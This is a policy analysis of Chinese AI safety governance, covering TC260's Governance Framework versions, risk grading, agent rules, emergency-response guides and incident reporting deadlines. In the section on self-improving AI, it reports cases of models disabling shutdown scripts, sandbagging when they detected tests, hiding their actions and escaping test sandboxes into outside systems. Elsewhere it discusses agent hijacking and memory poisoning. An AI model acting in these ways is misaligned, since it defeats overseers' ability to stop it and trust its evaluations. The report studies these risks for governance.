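The Plan has twenty headline indicators, of which eight are binding and twelve are only expected. The binding ones cover years of schooling, carbon emissions, air and water quality, forests, grain and energy. The indicator closest to AI is the core digital industries' share of the economy, a non-binding figure expected to rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. The NDRC's head, Zheng Shanjie, also cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. Officials can therefore be measured on AI's growth, but the Plan gives them no comparable figure to meet on its safety.

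Chapter 62 sets out how the government will carry out the Plan. For binding indicators and for tasks in public services, the environment and security, the authorities divide up the work and hold each body responsible for its share. For industrial development, they rely on favourable conditions. AI governance could fall under either approach. Its place in the part on digital development suggests the looser one, but a regulator could argue that risk control is a security task.

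Projects are chosen to fit the Plan, funds are allocated to those projects, and supervision covers both. Central funds go first to the major tasks, policies and projects that the Plan identifies. Many of these involve AI, including computing clusters, national bases for trying out applications and collections of training data. A monitoring platform or a testing laboratory could also become a funded project. A rule requiring a company to delay a dangerous model costs little to write, so officials have no particular budgetary reason to propose one.

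The Plan's strongest effect is on agencies' agendas. Every region and department must draw up work arrangements specific enough for others to assess, and must report progress to the Party's central leadership. The government evaluates the Plan halfway through and at the end, while discipline inspectors and auditors monitor its implementation. The CAC and its partners will therefore have to show some result on life-cycle risk management and the three-part formula. The Plan does not specify what form that result must take, so they could offer a voluntary standard.

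The Plan is not legally binding on companies. It will affect developers through whatever rules regulators write next, and through the grants, procurement and computing power that officials allocate in the meantime. The Third Plenum gave regulators until 2029, a year before the Plan ends, to establish an "AI safety supervision system", a phrase the Plan does not use.

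## The AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

China's leaders have said little about which dangers AI supervisors should look for. The fullest official list is in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which pairs risks with countermeasures and includes advice for the people who build, run and use AI. The committee published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, seven weeks after the text of the Third Plenum Decision came out. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. All three were released during National Cybersecurity Week, an annual public-awareness campaign.

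### Who writes the Framework

The CAC guides the drafting of the framework, and TC260 publishes it. For version 2.0, the national computer emergency response centre, which is also under the CAC, organised the work. The acknowledgements include research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre first among the drafting bodies. According to a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, 26 organisations took part.

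Some of the companies the Framework advises also help write it. They know what current models can do, so the text is much more technical than a Party document. But they have little reason to propose measures that would delay their own releases.

The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, similarly called version 3.0 "not mandatory" but a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products, in a state television interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, could mislead English readers because it describes the text as "enacted".

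The framework is written partly for foreign governments. TC260 wrote the first version to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. All three versions have an official English translation, which fills 82 of the 130 pages in 3.0. The Foreign Ministry cited 3.0 within a day of its release. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, referred to it when asked about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone.

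Sheehan and Singer nevertheless concluded that 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. Version 1.0 had led to domestic standards, and the CAC released 2.0 at a domestic event rather than waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly. The same argument holds for 3.0, which came out in Jinan, although the timing suited Xi's diplomats because he was due to visit Washington later that month.

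### How the parts fit together

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with five principles, followed by a classification of risks, technical countermeasures, governance measures, and guidelines for each stage of an AI system's life cycle. Three appendices cover grading, agents, and trustworthy AI.

The drafters sort risks by where they come from. Inherent risks are flaws in the models, algorithms, data or computing equipment. Application risks arise when people misuse AI or when a system fails in use. Derivative risks are AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and they extend to AI that escapes human control. (The English contents page calls these "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.)

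Each class of risk has its own technical countermeasures. Version 2.0, for example, calls for removing sensitive material from training data to counter the spread of weapons knowledge. The drafters had no real answer to some problems. They wrote only that assessment of how flaws in an open-source model spread to everything built on it "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

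The framework addresses its governance measures to regulators and industry bodies, and its guidelines to companies and users. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists legal frameworks, ethical reviews, supply chain security and shared risk databases among the governance measures in version 2.0. The guidelines were general advice in version 1.0 but had grown to more than thirty measures by version 2.0. For instance, a developer should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and a company deploying one should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities. Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for research and development, deployment, operation and use.

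This arrangement resembles the "life-cycle" risk management that the 15th Five-Year Plan calls for, so a ministry could cite the Framework as progress on that clause.

### The three versions compared

The table draws on 3.0 itself and on the accounts by Sheehan and Singer, Geopolitechs, SESEC, OhmyNews and Wen.

| Subject | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
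| Risk classes | Inherent and application | Inherent, application and derivative | Same three, with separate headings for agents and robots |
| Misuse for weapons | AI could help people obtain nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge | Extremists could retrieve such knowledge; developers should remove it from training data | Attackers could build and spread autonomous cyber weapons; China should study shared norms for catastrophic risks |
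| Open-source models | No authoritative discussion | Flaws spread to later models; criminals can train malicious ones | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Loss of control | An extreme scenario of self-aware AI | A governing principle; people keep the final decision | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown; a warning about self-improvement |
| Labour | A brief, ambiguous reference to views on employment | Demand for traditional labour falls | AI's effects on the structure of society remain a derivative risk |
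| Agents | No separate heading | No separate heading | Four risks and an appendix of about nine pages |
| Grading | No grading principles | Three factors | The same factors, with five levels |

Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as having three classes of risk, whereas Wen says derivative risks were introduced in 2.0. The disagreement is about labels, since 1.0 mentioned some social effects. SESEC finds that 2.0 kept the structure of 1.0 and added detail throughout, mainly because of the finer classification and the new grading principles.

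Chinese companies release many open-source models, so the framework's treatment of them is important. Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open weights, the downloadable numbers that make up a trained model. In version 3.0, TC260 adds that anyone can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that no update reaches every copy.

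But in the same paragraph TC260 also criticises closed models, whose makers set the safety rules alone and leave outsiders little way to audit them. Both criticisms are fair. By making both, TC260 avoids suggesting that open release, which China prefers, is more dangerous. That suits the companies on the drafting list and gives a regulator no reason to restrict open release.

On labour, version 1.0 of the Framework said only that AI was changing "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". Version 2.0, a year later, said that labour was losing value as a factor of production, and warned that people who rely on AI could lose the ability to learn and do research on their own. Sheehan and Singer count these additions among the biggest changes in 2.0. The additions broaden the Framework without singling out the most capable models.

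### From a distant scenario to a governing principle

TC260 mentioned loss of control in version 1.0, but only as a remote possibility. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* says the Framework recognises that advanced AI could obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. In 2024, *AI Safety in China #17* judged that 1.0 gave frontier risks "substantial treatment". TC260 had dropped such risks from a draft national standard that May, but included them again in the Framework, which companies did not have to follow.

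In version 2.0, TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of governance, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. A principle has more influence than an entry in a list of risks because the drafters are supposed to apply it to every measure that follows. They also put human control first in an appendix on trustworthy AI, which calls for a system of control at critical stages of an AI system and leaves the final decision to people. They proposed circuit breakers and one-click controls to stop a system in "extreme situations".

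Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an expert explainer that version 2.0 brought existential risks "into policy considerations". His examples were weapons of mass destruction made with AI's help and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour. Sheehan and Singer treat such explainers as useful evidence of how influential scholars read the text, but not a reliable forecast of what regulators will do.

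The proposed measures work better for ordinary AI than for the extreme case. A hospital can require a doctor to approve an AI system's diagnosis, and an operator can switch off a faulty chatbot. But a one-click control works only if the model does not interfere with it, and a year later TC260 reported that some models had done so.

The last of the five principles in version 3.0 is "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". Under it, TC260 first calls for stronger prevention of "prominent" risks, and the only example it gives is agents whose behaviour gets out of control. It then calls for a system of laws and regulations, technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, and ends with the aim that AI should always remain under human control.

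The middle of that passage repeats Xi's April 2025 formula in its original wording, not the Five-Year Plan's altered version. Xi called for both the formula and human control in his Shanghai speech of July 2026, and TC260 combined them in one principle two months later. The principle doesn't specify what developers should monitor or whom they should warn.

The fifth principle must also be applied alongside the others. TC260 opens the chapter by calling the promotion of innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). In the first principle, it asks regulators to be tolerant of AI research and applications, but also to act promptly against risks to the public, national security, and human survival and development. TC260 does not say what should happen when a promising model poses such a risk.

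### Self-improving AI and models that resist

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 describes a "self-accelerating" trend in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. It asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control, and says the matter needs attention and vigilance.

Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in 2025, had made a very similar argument in Shanghai fourteen months earlier. TC260 may not have taken it from him, since many researchers were making the same argument by 2026, but it now appeared in a document drafted under the CAC's guidance.

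In the summary of Thorbecke's (2026) column in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, TC260 warns that AI "may show" such a trend. The Chinese verb, 已显现出, means that the trend has already appeared. TC260 is therefore more definite about the trend than the summary suggests, though it leaves open whether people will lose control. It attaches no test or duty to the warning.

The classification of risks is more concrete. TC260 includes unexpected behaviour among the inherent risks of models. A model may gain system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

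A text box gives examples that TC260 attributes to industry reports, without naming any company. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could keep working after users told them to stop. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. In the most serious cases, models broke out of their isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

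The last description fits the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Thorbecke's column covers both that incident and a breach by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Chinese regulators could therefore not treat such escapes as a purely American problem, even though Chen Yixin, the state security minister, had just described AI-driven hacking as a threat from American models.

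TC260 concludes that the cases cast doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety evaluations work. If a model can recognise a test, regulators who rely on test results have a serious problem.

### The CAC's warning of 1 September

Two weeks before 3.0 came out, a CAC official made a similar point in public. On 10 September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran a brief headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". The main worry about "AIxBio", the use of AI in biology, is that it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

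The headline most likely refers to remarks that the CAC's Wang Lihong made on 1 September, at the press conference where she listed five AI risks. According to Outlook India, she called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments), cross safety boundaries and attack real production systems. The agency, the date and the subject of loss of control all match the headline. Outlook India's account does not mention biology, so Concordia AI may have drawn that part of the headline from a separate CAC statement.

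Wang's remark is stronger evidence of concern about frontier AI than her list of five risks, because she singled out frontier models and described a specific failure. TC260's boxed examples include almost the same sequence, from escaping isolation to breaking into real systems. Since the CAC guided the drafting, she was probably previewing material already in the draft.

### Agents and regulatory sandboxes

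Version 3.0 adds more new material on agents than on any other subject. TC260 identifies four risks: an agent can have the wrong identity or too many permissions; it can misunderstand its task, or an attacker can redirect it towards another goal; the tools it calls can be compromised; and its stored memory can be corrupted or stolen.

TC260 had already done much of the groundwork in a 90-page report. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes how the report identified eleven threats to agents and grouped them by perception, planning, memory and action. Most concerned everyday problems such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools, though the report also proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene. Version 3.0 again includes planning, memory and the use of tools among the agent risks, but it lists perception under robots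 and replaces it with identity and permissions.

The appendix on agents fills about nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, more than grading and trustworthy AI together. According to OhmyNews, it calls for each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and clear any running processes. The commentary compares this to how an employer hires staff, delegates work and handles departures.

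OhmyNews argues that China now regulates what AI does, while the American debate is about how powerful a model is. This describes the appendix well, since its measures apply to a simple agent with access to a bank account as well as to the most capable one. The appendix therefore extends oversight to agents as a new kind of product. It could still help with frontier risks, because an agent with few permissions can do less harm if it stops following instructions.

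A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product under supervision with some relief from the usual rules. It is different from the test environments, also called sandboxes, that models have escaped from. TC260 calls for flexible, dynamic and controllable sandboxes, and covers the subject in about one page. OhmyNews reports that the scheme includes entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which participants are exempt from liability.

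In the first principle, TC260 says that sandboxes should tolerate errors in new technologies and allow them to be corrected. Sandboxes would therefore relax oversight for some companies, but they would also let regulators learn how a product behaves before many people use it. How much they reduce risk depends mainly on which companies can enter and what the exemptions cover.

### How the grading method works

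TC260 introduced grading in version 2.0 so that regulators could match the strictness of their measures to the risk. In version 3.0, it lists the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use as grading factors. The Chinese text adds 等 ("and so on") to the list, which leaves graders free to consider other factors. OhmyNews reports that the method sorts AI into five risk levels and that more detailed rules for each industry will follow.

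The following illustrative assessment, which is not TC260's, covers an agent that shops and books travel for people and can pay from their accounts.

1. The grader first looks at the application scenario. If the agent counts as a shopping assistant, a mistake means an unwanted purchase. If it counts as a financial service, the grader also has to consider fraud and the safety of the payment system.
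2. The level of intelligence comes next. The agent plans several steps ahead and uses other companies' software, which points to a high level. But if users must approve each payment, it acts with much less independence. The grader has to decide whether "intelligence" means what the model could do or what the company allows it to do.
3. For scale, suppose that the agent has twenty million users. The grader could count them or the money that passes through the agent each day. A trial with five hundred employees would look small by either measure, even with exactly the same model.
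4. The grader then combines the three judgements. A lenient one might choose the middle of the five levels because people approve payments and banks can reverse some of them. A stricter one might choose the level above, because an attacker who took over the agent could reach millions of accounts at once.

The company can then choose measures to match, such as limiting the agent's permissions and requiring a person to approve high-risk payments, both of which are in the agent appendix. It would still have to decide how large a payment must be to count as high-risk, unless a financial regulator set the figure.

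The principle includes no numbers for the three factors and no weights for them, so two companies could grade the same agent differently without either misreading the text. With a measurable threshold, such as a number of users, a daily payment total or a score on a hacking test, they could get the same answer.

Sheehan and Singer found the version in 2.0 high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and noted that regulators in each sector are meant to adapt it. This division of work is reasonable because a bank regulator knows more about payments than TC260 does. Ten days after 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading risk, which could settle some of these questions.

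The method has a more serious weakness for frontier models. Two of the three factors depend on how people use an AI system, so a new model that exists only inside a laboratory has no scale and barely a scenario. The grader would have to decide whether its level of intelligence alone was enough for a high grade. Yet TC260's own examples include models that broke into outside systems during tests, before any customer had used them. A rule giving the top grade to any model with a very high level of intelligence would focus the method on frontier models, but the principle contains no such rule.

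### How much of version 3.0 concerns the frontier

The first 28 risks in version 3.0 cover agents, robots, all the inherent risks and the main effects on cybersecurity. They fill just under half of the risk chapter. The table lists each one once, under its main concern, but some would fit in two rows, so the figures are approximate.

| Main concern | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality and privacy | 6 | A model reveals personal information from its training data |
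| Reliability and safeguards | 5 | A model presents invented facts as true |
| Frontier behaviour and cyberattack | 4 | A model deceives its testers |
| Agents | 4 | Someone corrupts an agent's memory |
| Robots and other physical AI | 4 | A machine injures a person |
| Computing, components and supply chains | 3 | A foreign government cuts off chips |
| Content | 1 | False or biased training data leads to illegal output |
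| Bias and discrimination | 1 | An algorithm treats groups unfairly |

Frontier risks account for four of the 28 risks, or one in seven. Three concern cybersecurity: AI makes sophisticated attacks easier, traditional defences fall behind, and agents given a legitimate task start attacks on their own. The fourth is AI behaviour that departs from what people expect. Including the agent risks would raise the share to two in seven, but most of them also apply to ordinary agents.

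The low figure for content is misleading because TC260 covers most content and social risks later in the chapter. OhmyNews lists illegal information that threatens ideological security, cognitive warfare (attempts to manipulate what a population believes), the loss of cultural diversity, unequal access to AI and the limits that carbon targets impose. It also mentions "information cocoons", in which algorithms show people only what they already like. The frontier share of the whole chapter is therefore probably smaller than one in seven.

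TC260 accuses "individual countries" of maliciously blocking the global AI supply chain through technological monopoly and export controls, and classes the shortage of chips and software as an inherent risk of AI. Since trade restrictions are government decisions rather than flaws in a model, this category makes sense only if *anquan* means national security as well as safety. The English heading, "inherent safety risks", obscures this.

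Counting risks also gives a one-line risk the same weight as one with a page of examples. Frontier behaviour is more prominent than the table suggests, because two early boxed texts cover it, one on unexpected autonomy and the other on AI-run cyberattacks. The subject takes up more of version 3.0 than a reader of the Five-Year Plan would expect, but much less than its place in the preface and the fifth principle implies.

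In a state television report on version 3.0, republished in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' guardrails. Guardrail tests could include checking whether a model refuses to help with weapons, but he did not mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

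Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in all of version 2.0, while version 3.0 lists 28 before the midpoint of its classification. Even if they grouped some risks together, the list has grown. TC260 has paid more attention to frontier AI in each new version but has added other subjects at least as quickly.

### A preview of binding rules, or a substitute for them

Sheehan and Singer argue that the Framework could preview binding rules, and that China is likely to turn such guidance into technical standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Within another nine months, some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. The call for work on a grading standard followed version 2.0 even more quickly.

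Geopolitechs, writing when 2.0 came out, saw the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep influencing companies through TC260 without new law. The agency had not rushed to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and government policy had entered a "calmer phase". On this view, a new Framework every September shows that the CAC is active while it avoids the harder decision of what to prohibit.

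The two accounts are compatible. Geopolitechs also thought that the main value of 1.0 was in preparing more detailed rules, and Sheehan and Singer said that standards and model evaluations might spare China "burdensome new regulations". The accounts differ mainly on how much of the Framework will become compulsory, which may vary by subject.

Labelling only partly supports Sheehan and Singer's case. The CAC had required labels on synthetic content since January 2023, before the first Framework existed. The labelling standards added detail to that duty, and content is the subject the CAC regulates most confidently. The standards are therefore poor evidence that warnings about weapons or self-improving AI will follow the same route.

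Agents are a better test, because they are new and can involve loss of control. Outlook India reports that the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy in May 2026 that listed "operational loss of control" as a risk, and that work had begun on a mandatory safety standard for agents. Both came before version 3.0, so on agents TC260 was summarizing regulators' earlier decisions as much as forecasting later ones.

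The argument that the framework substitutes for binding rules is more convincing for the rarest and most severe risks. In version 3.0, TC260 asks for "attention and vigilance" towards self-improving AI and for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks. Officials could continue such work for years without imposing a duty on any developer. They may also be undecided about AI safety. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that it had risen much higher on the government's agenda, citing version 2.0 as an example, but thought the government had not yet made up its mind.

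## Monitoring, early warning and emergency response in practice

Chinese regulators have worked out emergency response in more detail than monitoring or early warning, the other two parts of Xi's April 2025 formula. In September 2025, TC260 published a guide to handling incidents in generative AI services, and the CAC set national deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Companies do most of the monitoring, and cybersecurity bodies have issued the best-documented warnings.

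| Part of the formula | What exists | Who runs it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Checks on live AI services; an entry for AI on a national list of risks to watch | Service providers; government departments | Unusual inputs, outputs or traffic |
| Early warning | Public alerts about particular products | The national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) and the industry ministry's vulnerability database | Flaws in widely used software |
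| Emergency response | TC260's guide and the CAC's reporting rules | Service providers, which report to regulators | An incident, graded by its effects |

None of these triggers is a test result showing what a model can do.

### Precedents from 2021 to early 2025

Chinese officials had applied similar ideas to AI before Xi did. The earliest example Wagner and Zhou gave in the DigiChina forum is the 2021 set of national AI ethics norms. As ethical guidance, the norms gave no agency the power to demand monitoring data or close a service.

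Interest in AI emergency response grew in the autumn of 2024. The first Governance Framework, published that September, included provisions on emergency response mechanisms, which a researcher at a government security-testing centre singled out in a commentary summarised by Concordia AI. The same month, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and other scientists called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness" (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). TC260 had a draft of its guide by December, four months before Xi addressed the Politburo.

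China's general emergency system is much older. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and rebuilding. Officials have used this sequence for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. Xi's formula covers only the two middle phases, but an official trained in the law would probably assume the other two.

AI entered this system on 25 February 2025, when the Party and the State Council released a new National Emergency Response Plan to replace the 2005 version. The plan lists AI among the risks that need monitoring. Concordia AI translates the entry as "AI safety" and reports that the list also includes animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Zhang and colleagues translate it as "artificial intelligence security" and mention earthquakes, network data security and infectious diseases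 alongside it. The Chinese word translated as "safety" or "security" is again *anquan*.

Zhang and colleagues take the list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which the researchers define as events on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The other items on the list give this reading some support, but they include financial anomalies, most of which never become disasters. The entry on AI shows that officials must monitor it, but not how severe they expect an AI accident to be or which kind they have in mind.

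The plan calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" in these areas, in Zhang and colleagues' translation. In disaster work, this usually means residents and local officials report what they see. The method could work for public AI services, since ordinary users can notice when a chatbot gives false answers, but they cannot see what an unreleased model can do.

### Monitoring falls mainly to companies

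TC260's guide advises providers to monitor system traffic and a model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, set up automatic alerts, and keep keyword libraries and a knowledge base of security risks. These measures can detect problems in a service that is already running. They are less useful for a model that a developer is still testing in-house, although some of the escapes that TC260 described a year later, in version 3.0 of its Framework, began in test environments.

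In version 3.0, TC260 linked such escapes to poor monitoring, warning that a model's abnormal reasoning can turn directly into real operations if behavioural constraints, isolation and real-time monitoring are weak. A developer that followed this logic would monitor its tests as closely as its public service.

Less is known about how the government monitors AI. The National Emergency Response Plan makes AI a subject of official monitoring. The supervision platform that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, proposed in September 2026 might eventually collect the information. Outside government, Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models.

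In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety that ranks risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence a "medium-low" priority. It judged the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

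A ranking like this is useful for deciding which products to inspect this year. It is less useful for emergency planning, because planners have to prepare for some events they do not expect soon. The ranking also depends on a likelihood estimate that needs frequent revision. CAICT made its estimate ten months before TC260 published its cases of models resisting shutdown.

### Early warning: the case of OpenClaw

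The clearest example of a Chinese AI warning concerns OpenClaw, the open-source agent that users nicknamed "lobster". Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted it quickly in early 2026. In February, the industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database issued an early warning about its "blurred trust boundaries". According to the warning, an agent that runs continuously, makes its own decisions and can call on outside resources might carry out unauthorised operations if it is given misleading instructions, configured incorrectly or maliciously taken over.

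CNCERT followed in March with a risk alert warning that OpenClaw could misunderstand what its user wanted and delete emails or core production data. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body, then told organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour in real time and to shut down and trace any problems. Central regulators also restricted the use of OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security.

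Zhang and colleagues regard the deletion of data against a user's wishes as a limited but real case of autonomous action that a person did not intend. The episode shows that Chinese agencies can warn the public about an AI product within weeks and back the warning with restrictions, at least on state-controlled organisations. The agencies' response also covered all three parts of Xi's formula, although they used their usual procedures for software vulnerabilities.

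The monitoring and warning system reacts to products already in use. CNCERT could warn about OpenClaw because many people had installed it and its permissions could be inspected. The same flaws would matter if the agent ran on a weaker model, so the warning concerned a type of product rather than frontier capability. In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges the harder problem that agents which start attacks on their own could cause large-scale cybersecurity incidents without any warning.

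A warning based on capability would have to come earlier. The best-developed Chinese scheme for such warnings is a voluntary risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk, and it covers cyberattack, biological threats and loss of control. A developer whose model approached a yellow line would add safeguards and oversight before continuing, and might have to stop development or release at a red line.

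### TC260's emergency response guide

TC260 took comments on its draft guide from 18 to 31 December 2024. It adopted the final text on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, and released it a week later. The guide supports the CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI and is meant for service providers and the government departments that respond to incidents. As a practice guide, it ranks below a national standard, so a regulator cannot fine a company merely for ignoring it.

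TC260 sorts incidents into ten categories, as MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports. It took them from an existing national standard on cybersecurity incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes three types, which are probably broader groupings of the same list:

- Content incidents involve harmful or illegal information, as existing AI standards define it. TC260's examples include a model that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data.
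- Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- Cyberattacks include tampering with the model itself and denial of service, in which an attacker overwhelms a system so that nobody can use it.

The provider then grades the incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Level 1, "especially major", would include AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Level 2, "major", would include a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Levels 3 and 4 are "significant" and "general". Providers should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately, and Level 4 incidents through routine channels.

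The guide divides incident handling into four phases. In the preparation phase, a provider writes response plans for different types and levels of incident, appoints and trains a response team, and runs drills. The second phase is monitoring and early warning. In the response phase, the team assesses the incident, activates a plan, investigates, contains the damage, and restores and tests the service. In the last phase, the team audits what happened and updates its plans and training.

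Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats the guide as a content control standard, though it also notes that the document deals with cyberattacks. That label is too narrow, since data leaks and attacks on models are not content problems. Concordia AI found that the guide closely parallels China's existing standards for managing cybersecurity incidents, which better describes how it works.

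On frontier risks, Concordia AI found that the guide, which tells companies what to do in an emergency, refers only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and does not mention loss of control or other dangerous misuse, such as help with weapons. TC260 knew about the risks it left out. On the day it adopted the guide, it also published version 2.0 of the Governance Framework, which makes preventing loss of control a governing principle.

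Concordia AI nevertheless expects the guide to build capacity that companies could later use for frontier risks. This is plausible for practical steps, since a team that has rehearsed suspending a service and calling the regulator can do both faster, whatever the reason. But the team would still need someone to decide which discoveries about a model justify those steps.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

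The CAC's Measures on the Management of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting took effect on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident and other operators have four, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). PwC's *China’s cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) specifies that these deadlines apply to more serious incidents, and ranks the requirements among the strictest in the world. Companies that fail to report face penalties.

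Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) traces the duty to report incidents, which predates the reporting deadlines, to the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It finds that the measures add detail to this duty without creating new substantive obligations.

The measures cover AI companies, but only some of the things that go wrong with their models. In its answers to reporters, the CAC said that the measures apply to anyone in China who builds or runs a network or provides services through one. This plainly includes the provider of an online chatbot. As DLA Piper (2025) also explains, an event counts as an incident only if it harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human action,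 a vulnerability, a defect in software or hardware, or a natural disaster.

If an intruder alters a chatbot's model and the incident is serious enough, the provider has to report it. It is less clear whether the provider has to report a chatbot that gives dangerous advice while all its systems work normally, because the definition of an incident does not mention AI. A regulator could call the chatbot a business application and the bad advice a result of defective software. The provider could reply that nothing has harmed the application. Regulators do not need the measures for illegal content, because the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI already require a provider that finds such content to stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

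An incident involving data may also fall under the industry ministry's trial emergency plan for data security incidents in industry and information technology, which uses the same four levels as TC260's guide. The plan covers data that is altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used, and puts a leading group inside the ministry in charge. A leak from a chatbot could therefore involve the ministry as well as the CAC.

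The Chinese deadlines are much shorter than those for AI incidents in the United States and the European Union, which Zhang and colleagues describe.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CAC measures | A serious incident at a critical infrastructure operator | 1 hour |
| CAC measures | A serious incident at another network operator | 4 hours |
| California's SB 53 | An AI incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
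| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An AI safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The foreign rules are slower but single out the developers of the most powerful models, who must also publish or maintain a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The EU code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign it must show that they meet the same legal obligations in another way. The Chinese rules are strict and apply to almost any organisation with a network, but they do not focus on frontier AI.

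### A chatbot that spreads a false alarm

The guide works best when an AI service causes visible harm. For example, a chatbot with fifty million users might repeat a false story from a web page as fact, telling people in several cities that a chemical plant has exploded and that they must leave at once.

The provider's monitoring should pick this up, but perhaps not immediately. A keyword library of forbidden political terms could miss a message that reads like ordinary safety advice. A sudden rise in complaints or in answers about evacuation would be more likely to set off an alert.

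The response team would then classify the event as a content incident. If it found that someone had planted the page to mislead the chatbot, it might also treat the event as data poisoning. This would also strengthen the case for reporting it under the CAC's measures, since an attack would have corrupted data the service relied on.

Grading the incident takes more judgement. The service is important because many people use it. The business loss may be small at first, while the harm to society depends on how many people leave home and what happens on the roads. TC260's example for Level 1 is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security, and a false report about a single plant might not be serious enough to qualify. Members of the team could reasonably disagree over whether it is Level 2 or Level 3.

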